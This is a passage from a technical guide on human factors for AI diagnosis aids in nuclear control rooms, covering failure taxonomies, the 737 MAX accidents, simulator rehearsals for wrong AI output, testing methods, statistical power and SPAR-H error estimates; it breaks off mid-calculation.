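This display directly addresses the error because it shows the fault that the crew might have overlooked and the reading that distinguishes it from the one they suspect. It also works when the crew has already settled on the wrong cause, whereas asking them for a diagnosis first may only make them more confident in it. The display needs a third option for readings that fit neither cause.

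The aid should not always show a rival diagnosis. If it lists a sensor fault beside every leak, even when three sensors agree and radiation is climbing, operators will learn to ignore the rival. The developer could have the aid show a rival only when its corrected probability is above a threshold such as 10 per cent, or when acting on the leading diagnosis would be dangerous if the rival were true. An unlikely sensor fault would still meet the second condition, because following the leak procedure when the real problem is a faulty sensor could overfill the pressuriser.

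For a small tube leak, showing rival causes is the best of the three remedies to start with, although it is supported more by reasoning about the task than by experiments. The designer could also ask the crew for a first diagnosis when there is time, but should leave out a confidence score until the developer has corrected it for the base rate. A trial would then need to compare the versions on the same wrong diagnoses from the AI and count how many each crew accepted, because operators asked which screen they trust most might choose the most persuasive one.

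## Preparing crews for wrong or missing AI output

Showing other possible causes will expose some wrong diagnoses, but the crew will still miss others, and sometimes the aid will produce no diagnosis. A plant has to train its operators for both wrong and missing diagnoses.

An aid can harm a crew's performance even when it is working correctly. It will report a leak that doesn't exist if a level sensor reads too low. If the developers never trained it on the fault that is happening, its panel can stay empty and the crew can conclude that the plant is healthy.

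### A taxonomy of automation failure

Researchers have often tested people by removing an automatic function without explanation. Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson argue in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that some definitions of failure are too narrow and others too broad to explain how people perform. They sort the ways automation can go wrong into four groups. The control room examples here are invented.

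| Group | What goes wrong | Control room example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary automation failure | The automation's own software, hardware or power supply fails | The aid's server loses power and the screen goes blank |
| Systemic automation failure | The automation works as designed, but bad input, a hidden plant fault or another automatic system defeats it | Sensor A reads low, so the aid reports a leak |
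| Human-automation interaction breakdown | The design misleads operators or hides what they need | The aid switches to a different model at low power and the screen does not show it |
| Human or organisational slip | People set up, understand or manage the automation badly | The night shift does not learn at handover that the aid is out of service |

Skraaning and Jamieson trace most entries in the last group to causes such as poor usability, inadequate training, fatigue and company policy, and they do not blame operators for this group.

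Systemic failures are the hardest to find afterwards, because an engineer who tests the aid will see it working correctly. They can also hide a real fault, as the charging controller does when it replaces the water lost through a leaking tube.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Their leading example is the 737 MAX. One aircraft crashed 12 minutes after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Another crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 (Daniels, 2020, *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents*).

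MCAS, the software that pushed the nose down, relied on one sensor for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Before MCAS acted, a false reading from that sensor had triggered a stall warning and made the pilots' instruments disagree. If a pilot corrected MCAS with the switches on the control yoke, it started again a few seconds later. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and cut the power to the motor that moved the tail.

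Skraaning (2024) writes in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* that the automation in the 737 MAX 8 accidents worked flawlessly and as its designers intended. Unreliable input made it uncontrollable, and the pilots' interaction with it then broke down. The accidents therefore fit more than one group. The false reading caused a systemic failure, while hiding MCAS from the pilots was a weakness in the interaction. *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency*, which Skraaning and Jamieson wrote with Jeffrey Joe, concentrates on how MCAS was hidden and calls the case a catastrophic failure of transparency.

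The Jakarta aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight. The crew on that flight, with a third pilot in the cockpit, cut the power to the motor and landed safely. Indonesian investigators found no record in the aircraft's log of the continuous stall warning or the procedure the crew had used, so the next crew did not know about them. A control room crew that catches a wrong diagnosis should record what the aid displayed and which reading exposed the error, because the next shift may face the same faulty sensor.

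### Do the groups overlap?

The journal published 15 commentaries on the taxonomy. In one, Shayne Loft asked how faulty logic that produces a bad answer differs from "misleading support", which the taxonomy puts in another group. He also asked how a hidden logic problem differs from a hidden mode of operation.

Skraaning and Jamieson reply that they grouped failures by shared characteristics rather than by their effects on operators. An elementary failure removes something the automation could do, whereas an interaction breakdown is a weakness in the design. Designers usually create hidden modes on purpose, even if unwisely, while logic faults are accidental.

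This grouping helps an engineer decide whether to repair the code or redesign the screen, but it is little use to an operator, who cannot see what the designer intended. A trainer should therefore choose failures from all four groups, then organise the rehearsals by what the crew would see.

The taxonomy also helps find gaps in research. In a review of 164 road-vehicle studies described by Skraaning and Jamieson, two other commentators, Kanaan and Donmez, matched 93 automation failures to the taxonomy's groups. Only two of the studies used a systemic failure. Researchers have studied how drivers respond to sudden takeovers far more than how they respond to automation that works correctly but uses false information.

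### Harder tasks and less practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the parts that the designers could not work out how to automate. The operator has to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

People are poor at watching for something that almost never happens. Operators taking over from automation also need skills that weaken without use and an up-to-date picture of the plant, which takes time to build. More reliable automation gives them less practice, so they need more training. Bainbridge also warned that later operators would lack the experience of the first people to supervise automated plants, who had learned by running them manually.

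If a diagnosis aid handles the ordinary faults, operators could lose the practice that teaches them how level, flow and radiation change together. They would still have to diagnose the faults the aid gets wrong, which are likely to be the unusual ones.

There is little direct evidence that control room operators lose skill this way, and no published study appears to have measured it. Bye raises the open question of whether a generation of operators that has only ever monitored and reviewed could still step in.

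Older laboratory experiments provide indirect evidence. A MITRE review of research on failure detection describes five years of experiments by Kessel and Wickens, in which people who passively monitored a system were generally slower to detect and recover from a failure than people who controlled it. Some earlier experiments favoured automatic control. These studies compared ways of working and did not track how a trained person's skills changed over years of disuse. Aviation researchers report that pilots lose manual flying skill, but flying by hand is a different skill from diagnosing a leak.

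Licensed operators already train in simulators, and in the United States they must pass an operating test every year. This helps protect their ability to diagnose only if they sometimes practise without the AI aid.

A plant could switch the aid off in one simulator session in four and have crews diagnose ordinary faults as well as emergencies. It could also time these unaided diagnoses and check their accuracy before it installs the aid and every year afterwards. If crews became slower or less accurate, the plant would have a reason to add more unaided practice. The results would also give researchers some of the data they lack.

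### Failures to rehearse

Pilots regularly encounter equipment that fails or behaves unexpectedly, according to research for the FAA, the US aviation regulator. A control room crew may go years without seeing its AI aid make a serious mistake, so crews have to get that experience in a simulator. Van Paassen and colleagues (2024) argue that workers will still need training for equipment failures after AI is introduced.

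| What the crew sees | What the instructor has done | What the crew should do |
|---|---|---|
| A blank screen | Switched off the aid | Announce the loss and diagnose from the boards |
| An unchanged diagnosis while readings move | Frozen the aid's data | Check the time of the last update |
| A confident wrong diagnosis | Made one sensor drift | Compare duplicate sensors |
| A familiar diagnosis that leaves some readings unexplained | Introduced a fault missing from the training data | Look for causes the aid does not list |
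| No warning | Started a leak that the charging controller hides | Notice the rise in charging flow |
| A correct diagnosis with weak evidence | Started a small leak with little change in radiation | Check it, then accept it |

The last case is there because a crew that sees only failures will learn to reject everything.

Crews may find some wrong outputs much harder to notice than others. Bye (2020), in *Experiments performed in Halden simulators, the link between technology and crew roles*, describes a computerised procedure system that sometimes showed a red cross beside a condition the plant met (a false negative) or a green tick beside one it did not meet (a false positive). Unlicensed operators in a training centre spotted the false crosses but missed the false ticks. *Operator Response to Failure of a Computerized Procedure System* (Taylor, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2018) also reports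 on this work.

The likely reason is that crews stop and look when they see a cross but carry on when they see a tick. A diagnosis that matches what the crew already suspects could have the same effect as a tick.

In a follow-up at a nuclear plant's training simulator, the crew checked everything and noticed the false ticks. The plant's rules required this checking, and the crew had trained in it. The result is encouraging, but the crew's experience and workplace also differed from the first group's, so the training may not explain the whole improvement. Checking everything also takes effort, and Bye asks how it affects workload.

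Skraaning and Jamieson suspect that training crews to follow procedures may not prepare them for systemic failures, which require problem-solving. They also mention research on drivers suggesting that people understand automation better when training emphasises their own responsibilities rather than the automation's limits, though they say they lack expertise in this area. Instructors could cover both responsibilities and limits for the aid by assigning one operator to compare the sensors and explaining which errors the comparison can catch.

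### Warning signs and stopping rules

*Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), one of the commentaries on the taxonomy, asks designers to show the automation's limits, how close it is to them, whether its data are valid and how to intervene. A crew using the diagnosis aid could watch for these signs:

- The aid has not updated for more than a minute.
- The plant is in a state the developers did not test, such as very low power or with a major pump out of service.
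- A sensor the aid relies on disagrees with its duplicates.
- The readings are unlike those in the training data.
- The diagnosis keeps changing or leaves an important reading unexplained.
- The plant does not respond to the crew's first action as the diagnosis predicts.

The crew should stop using the aid immediately if they see either of the first two signs. For the others, they should pause any action based on the diagnosis and check the diagnosis against a source the aid has not used. If the check contradicts the diagnosis, or nobody can complete it in time, they should stop using the aid. Stopping at every sign would leave them without help during complicated events, when several readings are likely to look strange.

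Any operator should be able to have the crew stop using the AI without proving that it is wrong. The supervisor announces the stop, someone hides the AI's diagnosis so that nobody keeps glancing at it, and the crew returns to the alarm response procedure. They should not switch the AI back on during the same event, because an answer that starts to look right again may come from the same bad data. An engineer can investigate afterwards.

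These rules work only if the crew can manage without the aid. A plant should therefore never count on the aid when deciding how many operators to employ or how quickly they can respond. Vendors of small reactors often cite automation as a reason for smaller crews, but *A Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Taxonomy for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)* (2026), from Sweden's nuclear safety regulator, SSM, says no reliable operating experience supports this yet.

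### Keeping the second check independent

Assigning the shift technical advisor to check the aid may not give the crew an independent check. Bye reports that in a Halden study with Swedish operators, adding an advisor did not improve the crew's general performance, although it helped in some circumstances. The supervisor gave the advisor tasks, and the advisor became another member of the team instead of staying independent. The researchers noticed that advisors had a better overview when they watched the crew by video from a separate room and did not interact with them. Halden still planned to test this observation, so it is a weak basis for moving advisors out of the control room.

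A plant could still protect the checker's role by giving that person no other work during a diagnosis. The checker would state a likely cause before seeing the aid's answer and, where possible, would use different instruments from those the aid uses.

### One rehearsal: the drifting level sensor

In the invented plant, the instructor makes sensor A drift low without telling the crew. The instructor also disables the panel that compares the sensors, because the crew needs to practise comparing them on the boards. Charging flow rises, and the true pressuriser level climbs by 0.2 percentage points a minute from its normal 55 per cent.

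After 30 minutes, an alarm indicates high charging flow and the aid displays "steam generator tube leak". Sensor A reads 53 per cent, and sensors B and C read 61 per cent. The crew has ten minutes to investigate before the instructor expects a decision.

| Minutes since the drift began | True level if charging stays the same | True level if the crew adds more water at minute 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 61% | 61% |
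| 40 | 63% | 63% |
| 70 | 69% | 75% |
| 95 | 74% | 85% |
| Automatic shutdown at 92% | Minute 185 | About minute 112 |

A well-prepared crew reads the diagnosis aloud as a suggestion. The supervisor asks the chemists for samples while one operator checks radiation and another, who has not seen the aid's screen, compares the three level sensors. The second operator reports that sensors B and C agree and that both readings are rising. The supervisor puts the leak procedure on hold and orders the charging controller switched to sensor B. Charging flow falls, as it should if sensor A is at fault. The crew stops using the aid for this event but still waits for the samples, since a faulty sensor does not rule out a leak.

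An unprepared crew opens the leak procedure and adds water at minute 40. The instructor lets them continue until minute 70, which gives them half an hour to notice the mistake. They cannot safely rely on the chemists to catch it, because if the supervisor requested samples at minute 35, the results would arrive an hour later, only about 17 minutes before the reactor shut down.

After the exercise, the instructor asks each operator when they first had doubts and whether they said so. One operator may have seen sensor B's reading and assumed the aid had already accounted for it. On another day, the crew faces a real leak that starts with the same alarm and diagnosis, because otherwise they may learn only that the aid is wrong whenever charging flow is high.

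### What Halden has tested so far

Halden researchers have built a small laboratory, HAMMSAT, to study systemic failures. Each operator works alone on a simulated small reactor, using the displays and automation that came with the simulator. Skraaning describes scenarios in which the automation masks a plant fault, continues toward its goal despite a fault, conflicts with another automatic system or operates beyond its limits. The researchers want to find out how these failures affect operators and safety, then test ways to help.

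A 2023 conference programme from Norway's Institute for Energy Technology (IFE), which runs the Halden project, lists a report on operators' responses to systemic failure. IFE's *Enlarged Halden HTO Programme Review Group (EHPRG) meeting 2025* (2025) lists a second HAMMSAT experiment. Neither programme gives results, and none appear to have been published openly. A designer looking for them could start with the NRC's *Regulatory Significance of Halden Human-Technology-Organization Project Research Activities for 2021-2023* (2024), which covers the period of the first report.

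HAMMSAT tests one operator at a time, so it cannot show whether a second person would catch the error. Its scenarios also use the simulator's built-in automation, not an AI diagnosis aid. Studies with whole crews are harder to arrange. NEA's *Halden Human Technology Organisation (HTO) Project* reports that one crew took part in studies at the project in 2022 and seven in 2023.

IFE's *Enlarged Halden HTO Programme Review Group (EHPRG) meeting 2026* (2025), a draft programme for 12–15 October, includes a simulator study of operators who lose their overview display. Losing a display is more like losing an AI aid's output than getting a wrong answer from it.

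### Giving bad advice on purpose

Bye suggests, as a "wild idea", that a language model could keep operators active by giving them good and bad advice in random order. They would know that some of the advice was wrong, so they could not accept it passively.

Airport security does something similar. Software adds pictures of fake weapons to X-ray scans and then reveals the test, so the screener gets immediate feedback and no passenger is at risk. This would be much harder in a control room. If the bad advice came from the language model's own hallucinations, as Bye suggests, the software might be unable to identify which answers to correct. An operator might also act before a correction appeared, or dismiss a genuine warning as another test.

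The extra errors could easily outweigh the extra vigilance. Suppose 60 of every 1,000 diagnoses are wrong and crews catch half, accepting the other 30. If the plant replaced 100 of the correct diagnoses with false ones, crews would face 160 wrong diagnoses and would have to catch about 81 per cent of them to accept no more than 30.

Giving crews deliberately wrong AI advice is worth trying in a simulator, where instructors can choose each wrong answer, stop the exercise and explain the error. In a working plant, the software should never give the crew advice that its designers know to be false.

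## Testing the AI with operators in a simulator

Rehearsals prepare crews for wrong advice, but to learn whether a diagnosis aid is safe enough to install, its designer needs to test whether crews do worse with it than without it. Researchers can do this in a simulator, where they can introduce a cracked tube or a false sensor reading without endangering a plant, and repeat the same event with every crew.

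### Planning a test the aid could fail

The designer first chooses events according to what the aid will do in each of them. For the invented aid, four would be a reasonable minimum:

| Event | What the aid displays | What the designer learns |
|---|---|---|
| A tube leaks | Tube leak | How much time a right answer saves |
| Level sensor A drifts low | Tube leak | Whether crews add water to a pressuriser that is already filling |
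| The charging flow meter reads high, a fault missing from the training data | Tube leak | Whether crews look for causes the aid does not list |
| A tube leaks after the aid has stopped | Nothing | How long crews take to notice and to diagnose the leak themselves |

The faulty flow meter is the hardest case. The controller relies on the meter's reading and supplies too little water, so the level dips while the indicated charging flow rises. All three level sensors agree, so comparing them does not reveal the fault as it would with a drifting level sensor. The crew has to notice that radiation has not risen or wait for the chemists.

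As in training, crews also need ordinary events that the AI diagnoses correctly, placed between the ones it gets wrong. A crew's response to the AI's first wrong diagnosis is the best evidence of how the crew would respond in normal use, so the designer should vary which fault comes first from crew to crew.

For comparison, the same crews also work without the aid, using their usual boards and procedures. If the aid's screen includes a sensor comparison that the boards lack, some runs should provide that comparison without the AI. Otherwise, an improvement due to the display may be attributed to the AI. Crews remember a fault they have already solved, so each event needs two versions that are equally difficult but differ in detail. Half the crews get the aid in one version and half in the other, and half of all crews do the aided run first.

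The designer writes down the pass criteria before the first run, because afterwards it is easy to find some measure on which the aid did well. In this invented test, the aid fails if any crew overfills the pressuriser because of its advice. It also fails if its wrong diagnoses could delay crews by more than five minutes on average compared with no aid. Time saved by right answers cannot make up for either failure.

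During each run, the instructor follows a script, gives every crew the same answers over the phone and does not help a crew that is going wrong. The researchers record the plant readings, screens and conversations. After the last run, they interview each operator separately, before the crew has agreed on one version of events, and replay the recording to ask when the operator had doubts. They wait until then because revealing a wrong diagnosis earlier would change how the crew behaves in the remaining runs.

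A crew that never finds the fault has no diagnosis time. Leaving that crew out of the analysis would make the aid look better, so the researchers should count it as a failure and report it alongside the average diagnosis time.

### What each measure captures and misses

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Task outcome | Whether the crew found the fault and kept the plant safe | Luck, such as choosing the right procedure for a bad reason |
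| Time | Delay before a diagnosis or action | Whether a slow crew was checking carefully |
| SAGAT | What operators know when the simulation stops | What they knew between stops |
| SART | How well operators think they understood | Confident mistakes |
| NASA-TLX | How demanding the run felt | Short peaks |
| Eye tracking | Where operators looked, and for how long | Whether they understood what they saw |
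| Expert ratings | Teamwork, checking and reasoning | Little in principle, but experts who know the outcome may judge by it |

In the situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT), researchers stop the simulation, hide the displays and ask operators about the plant. They can then check the answers against the simulator's record. In the drifting-sensor event, an operator who answers that the level is 53 per cent has read sensor A correctly, but the actual level is 61 per cent. A question about sensor B may prompt the operator to check it as soon as the simulation restarts, so researchers should also ask about healthy equipment.

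In the situation present assessment method (SPAM), a researcher asks the operator questions without stopping the simulation or hiding the displays. The operator then has to answer the questions while running the plant.

SART, the situation awareness rating technique, is a questionnaire that operators usually fill in after a run:

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

Understanding covers how much information the operator had, how good it was and how familiar the situation seemed. Demand covers how unstable, complex and variable the situation was, and supply is the attention the operator had available. An operator who accepted a false diagnosis of a tube leak without questioning it might rate understanding 18, demand 6 and supply 20, for a score of 32. A colleague who noticed that the sensors disagreed might rate them 12, 15 and 22, for a score of only 19. The operator who was wrong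 gets the higher score, so SART should never be the only measure of awareness in a test of wrong advice.

The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, asks for six ratings. *A Dynamic and High-Precision Method for Scenario-Based HRA Synthetic Data Collection* (2025) gives an unweighted version, which its researchers used with operators of a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in a simulator:

workload = [mental demand + physical demand + time pressure + effort + frustration + (100 − performance)] ÷ 6

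Here a high performance rating means that the operator felt successful. A half-hour session gets a single score, which five desperate minutes may hardly affect. A low score isn't always a good sign either, because a crew that immediately accepts a wrong diagnosis will find the work easy until the plant's condition worsens.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction*, criticise SAGAT and SART for failing to track how awareness changes during an event. They propose a model that uses 212 reports of events at Chinese plants to estimate awareness from factors such as training quality and stress. Part of the model predicts SART scores, with an average error of 13.8 per cent. Even a perfect prediction of a SART score would repeat SART's mistakes, including the high score for the confident operator. Chen and colleagues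 also take the lack of a significant difference between predicted and actual scores as a sign of agreement, but a small test can easily miss a real difference.

Eye tracking can show whether anyone looked at the radiation monitor before opening the leak procedure. Two experts should score the recordings independently, ideally from video that stops before the outcome is clear, although they will usually still be able to see whether the crew had the aid.

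### What eight crews can show

Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a real effect. Researchers often aim for 80 per cent. The following calculation assumes that eight crews each do one run with the aid and one without, that the differences between each crew's two runs are roughly normally distributed, and that the researchers use a two-sided t-test at the usual 5 per cent level.

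The effect size d is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, which measures how much they vary from crew to crew. The test statistic is:

t = d × √n

where n is the number of crews and d comes from the test results. With eight crews, t must be above 2.365 or below −2.365 to count as significant. Because the observed t varies by chance, the true value of d × √n has to be about 3.27 for the test to pass that threshold four times out of five. The smallest effect that the test is likely to detect is therefore 3.27 ÷ √8, or about 1.16 standard deviations.

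| True effect, in standard deviations | Chance that eight crews reveal it | Crews needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23% | 34 |
| 0.8 | About 50% | 15 |
| 1.0 | 68% | 10 |
| 1.16 | 80% | 8 |

If the differences in diagnosis time have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, the test will probably miss an average delay much shorter than 11.6 minutes. If crews average five minutes slower with the aid in the test, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 3.4 minutes faster to 13.4 minutes slower. That result is not statistically significant, but it is still consistent with a delay long enough to matter.

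An aid meets the five-minute pass criterion only if the longest average delay compatible with the results, calculated as a one-sided 95 per cent limit, is under five minutes. With eight crews and no observed difference, that limit is 6.7 minutes, so the aid fails. With about 27 crews, an aid that causes no delay would have an 80 per cent chance of passing.

Counting mistakes has the same problem. If none of the eight crews follows a wrong diagnosis, the true rate could still be as high as 31 per cent. If four of the eight follow it, the true rate is probably at least 16 per cent, which is enough to reject the aid. It is therefore much easier to show with eight crews that an aid is bad than that it is good. Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment on automated procedures also had eight crews, so it has the same limit.

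Testing each crew on several matched events would reduce random variation. But three runs by one crew are not equivalent to one run by each of three crews, because the same people bring the same habits to every run.

### Licensed crews and their substitutes

Finding 27 licensed crews would be very hard. *Studying Control Room Operations on a Shoestring Budget* explains that even large research organisations struggle to recruit enough licensed operators, because operators are expensive and their plants need all of their time. Simulators are scarce too. *The evolution of the Human Systems and Simulation Laboratory* (Hall, Joe and colleagues, 2022) cites a 1992 survey in which plants used their training simulators for an average of 2,000 hours a year, or about 38 hours a week. Each of these simulators copies one control room exactly, so researchers can't easily add a new display.

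Research simulators are more flexible. Idaho National Laboratory has one with 15 large glass panels that can imitate the boards of different plants. Halden's can also imitate particular plants, but Hall and colleagues note that its displays may be more digital than those in American control rooms. A crew used to analogue boards would then have to learn an unfamiliar control room as well as the AI aid.

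The NRC has tried to find ways to use less experienced people in tests. Its Human Performance Test Facility programme began in 2012, partly because much of the evidence behind the agency's human factors guidance came from aviation and defence. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues explain in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* that the programme used its first three large experiments to develop a way of testing novices on common control room tasks. In a fourth, formerly licensed operators used a full-scale simulator, and the NRC team says the results further validated the earlier findings.

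A former operator on the research team played a scripted supervisor to keep the runs comparable, because crews can otherwise take many different routes to a good outcome. Using a scripted supervisor suits a study of how quickly people read a gauge, but it is a poor way to test a diagnosis aid, because a real supervisor might question the diagnosis or accept it too soon.

The facility's later work shows why a test needs several measures. In two experiments, participants acted as reactor operators in three-person crews and followed simulated emergency procedures. One experiment compared software that needed the operator's consent to act and software that acted unless the operator objected. More automation made some responses faster, but it did not consistently reduce workload and sometimes increased time pressure, particularly in simpler tasks. Average trust ratings hardly differed between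 the two types of software. Brain and heart measurements revealed some effects that did not appear in the participants' ratings.

Idaho National Laboratory uses Rancor, a simplified reactor simulator that students can learn quickly. In a preliminary test, four licensed operators performed better on it than the students and unlicensed operators in earlier studies, and said it was representative of real control room work. *Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability (HUNTER) Demonstration* (Park, Boring and colleagues, 2022) analyses the differences between professional and student operators on Rancor. One study in this line of research compared 20 professionals with 20 students on time, errors, workload, awareness, attention and the number of control actions. The laboratory says that studies with students and simple simulators should complement full-scope studies, not replace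 them.

A good way to test an AI aid is to have students, perhaps 40 of them, help choose between screen layouts, and to save the licensed crews for testing wrong diagnoses. If students overlook a warning because it is small and grey, licensed operators may overlook it too, and the designer can fix it cheaply. But how plausible a false diagnosis sounds depends on how well someone knows the plant. Students may accept one that an operator would reject at once, or have too little experience to be misled by a familiar pattern.

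### AI guidance in a simulated chemical plant

One of the fullest control room tests of AI guidance comes from outside the nuclear industry. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, 2024) recruited 92 people to run a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Their average age was 25, and most were master's students in chemical engineering at the Politecnico di Torino in Italy. Each participant worked alone, after watching a short video and receiving 30 to 45 minutes of training.

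The researchers divided them into four groups of 23, each with one more kind of support than the last:

| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All white | Paper | No |
| 2 | Coloured by priority | Paper | No |
| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes |

The AI detected a fault early, described its possible consequences and listed a few steps to take. Participants could follow the AI, the full procedure or both. Comparing Group 4 with Group 3 separates the effect of the AI from the effects of the coloured alarms and the screen, which comparing "old" and "new" control rooms would not do.

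Every participant dealt with three faults in the same order. In the easiest, an automatic pressure controller failed and the participant had to adjust the flow of nitrogen into a tank by hand. In the next, the nitrogen supply failed and the backup started slowly. In the hardest, a cooling fault could have overheated the reactor while alarms flooded the screen, and the participant had to keep the reactor safe for 18 minutes.

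*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) analyses the simulator records of 87 participants. In the two easier events, people with the AI reacted and recovered faster than those with only the screen procedures, and set off fewer alarms. In the second event they also adjusted the controls more accurately (p = 0.001) and had better plant outcomes (p = 0.004). In the hardest event, the only significant difference was that people with the AI acknowledged more alarms.

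The error rate did not differ significantly between these two groups in any event, and in the easiest event almost everyone succeeded. "Optimal performance" in the first two events meant being among the fastest quarter of participants, so the AI's advantage there is largely in speed. The analysis included more than 30 significance tests comparing these two groups, of which one or two would probably be significant by chance, but the differences in speed are too strong to be explained by chance.

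In the hardest event, Group 2, which had coloured alarms but no AI, made significantly fewer errors than Group 1 (p = 0.034), although both groups used the same paper procedures. By comparison, moving the procedures to a screen changed little.

Amazu and colleagues then built two statistical models to predict who would succeed, a Bayesian network and a logistic regression. The models disagree about the AI where it matters most:

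| Modelled chance of success | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 (AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second event, Bayesian network | 69% | 87% | 86% | 91% |
| Second event, regression | 79% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Hardest event, Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| Hardest event, regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

The network ranks the AI group third in the hardest event, while the regression ranks it first. The regression has a single coefficient for the group, which suggests it treats Groups 1 to 4 as equal steps along one scale. A model like that would tend to show steady improvement even if the AI made things worse. With about 21 people in each group, the experiment was likely to detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more in measures such as time. It is still unknown whether the AI helped, harmed or made no difference in the hardest event.

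The models were also meant to find warning signs that a control room could monitor without eye trackers or skin sensors. In an average check, the network identified about 18 of 23 failures and predicted three or four that did not happen. The number of alarms was its best predictor, but a failing operator sets off more alarms, so the count may be a result of the failure rather than an early sign of it. Reaction time did not help predict errors, so judging an aid by how fast operators respond may be misleading.

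When Amazu and colleagues added the questionnaires, the SART score strongly predicted success, but the SPAM score was not included in the model. Participants filled in SART after each event, when many could tell how it had gone, so success may have raised their scores.

SART and SPAM also gave different results when the team compared 25 people who had the AI with 23 who did not. SART showed no significant difference in awareness, but SPAM scores were lower with the AI. Overall workload was similar, though people with the AI were less frustrated. The lower SPAM scores would be consistent with people following the steps without working out what was wrong. However, the researchers had changed some of the questions. They asked people without the AI which alarm needed attention first, and people with it what the AI's advice was about. Amazu and colleagues publish both sets of questions, so readers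 can compare them. A control room test should ask every crew the same questions about the plant.

Notes taken during the runs explain some of these results. In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report that several participants did not notice the AI's advice at first, and some skipped crucial steps in it. Many preferred the full procedures and turned to the AI only when time was short. When participants tried to follow both, they sometimes thought the two conflicted, became confused and stopped using the AI. The aid for the tube leak should therefore link to steps in the approved procedure instead of displaying its own shorter version beside it.

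Other problems had nothing to do with AI. One participant shut down the plant while trying to close a window, because the buttons for both actions were blue. In the hardest event, the supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none of them managed to ignore the other alarms. A designer who tested only the aid's panel would miss problems like these.

The experiment's main gap is that it never tested deliberately wrong advice, such as a confident diagnosis of a fault that did not exist. Participants used the AI only on these three faults, which the researchers had built it to handle. The participants were also mostly students, and Amazu and colleagues say that working operators might respond differently. The results support improving the alarms first, then using AI guidance to save time on known faults.

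### Nuclear tests of diagnosis aids

Nuclear researchers have tested similar aids on people, but on a smaller scale. In 2012, Hsieh and colleagues had graduate students act as operators and use software that helped them identify the right abnormal operating procedure. The students decided faster, made fewer errors and reported less mental workload. The researchers did not measure awareness.

*Concept of an intelligent operator support system for initial emergency responses* describes Korean software that takes over the first steps of the emergency procedures. The software monitors many readings at once, diagnoses the accident and displays the risks on a diagram that links the plant's safety goals to the equipment they depend on. It uses rules written by engineers, so its errors would differ from those of a machine-learning aid.

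In a trial reported in 2024, participants agreed that this system could speed up their work and reduce their workload, but worried that it would weaken their overall grasp of the plant. Some questionnaire scores differed significantly with the system, but eye tracking showed no significant difference in where people looked. The trial may have been too small to detect one, or people may have felt a difference that did not change how they monitored the plant. The participants' worry matches the lower SPAM scores in the chemical plant. A designer could test for this loss of understanding directly by stopping the simulation and asking participants what the plant is doing.

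No published nuclear test appears to have given licensed crews both right and wrong diagnoses from an AI aid and compared their performance with that of the same crews working unaided. The 2026 Chinese experiment on steam generator control and Halden's HAMMSAT studies did not test diagnosis aids. Eight crews would be enough for a first test, since a dangerous aid could fail in the first few runs.

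## Estimating human error and passing regulatory review

A plant that wants to install a diagnosis aid needs good simulator results. Its risk analysts must also estimate how often crews will misdiagnose a fault with and without the aid, and regulatory reviewers will judge whether the changed control room is still safe.

Analysts estimate human error through human reliability analysis. They identify the tasks on which safety depends, describe the conditions in which crews perform them, and estimate the probability that a person or crew fails at each one, called the human error probability. They enter these probabilities into the plant's probabilistic risk assessment, a model that combines equipment failures and human errors to calculate how often accidents would happen. Suppose a level sensor in the invented plant drifts once every ten years. Crews would misdiagnose the drift on average once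 every 250 years if their probability of error is 0.04, and about once every 15 years if it is 0.67.

### A SPAR-H estimate for the tube leak

SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis) is one of the simplest methods in use for estimating human error. Idaho National Laboratory developed it for the NRC, and the manual is *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* (Gertman, 2005, NUREG/CR-6883). The analyst starts with an error probability of 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action.

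"Diagnosis" here means all the thinking from interpreting readings to deciding to act. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011) explain in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* that the lower figure for action comes from error rates for simple acts such as pressing a button. They expect analysts to include both diagnosis and action unless there is a good reason to leave one out. The example below covers only diagnosis.

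The analyst then rates eight performance shaping factors, which are conditions that make an error more or less likely. Each rating has a multiplier:

| Factor | Multipliers for diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Available time | Inadequate: certain failure; barely adequate: 10; nominal: 1; extra: 0.1; expansive: 0.01 |
| Stress | Extreme: 5; high: 2; nominal: 1 |
| Complexity | High: 5; moderate: 2; nominal: 1; obvious diagnosis: 0.1 |
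| Experience and training | Low: 10; nominal: 1; high: 0.5 |
| Procedures | Not available: 50; incomplete: 20; poor: 5; nominal: 1; diagnostic or symptom-based: 0.5 |
| Interface | Missing or misleading: 50; poor: 10; nominal: 1; good: 0.5 |
| Fitness for duty | Unfit: certain failure; degraded: 5; nominal: 1 |
| Work processes | Poor: 2; nominal: 1; good: 0.8 |

For the tube leak, the analyst rates stress as high, because the guidance gives anomalous readings and unexpected alarms as examples of that level. Complexity is moderate, since the crew has to combine several readings that could point to more than one cause. If everything else is nominal, the estimate is:

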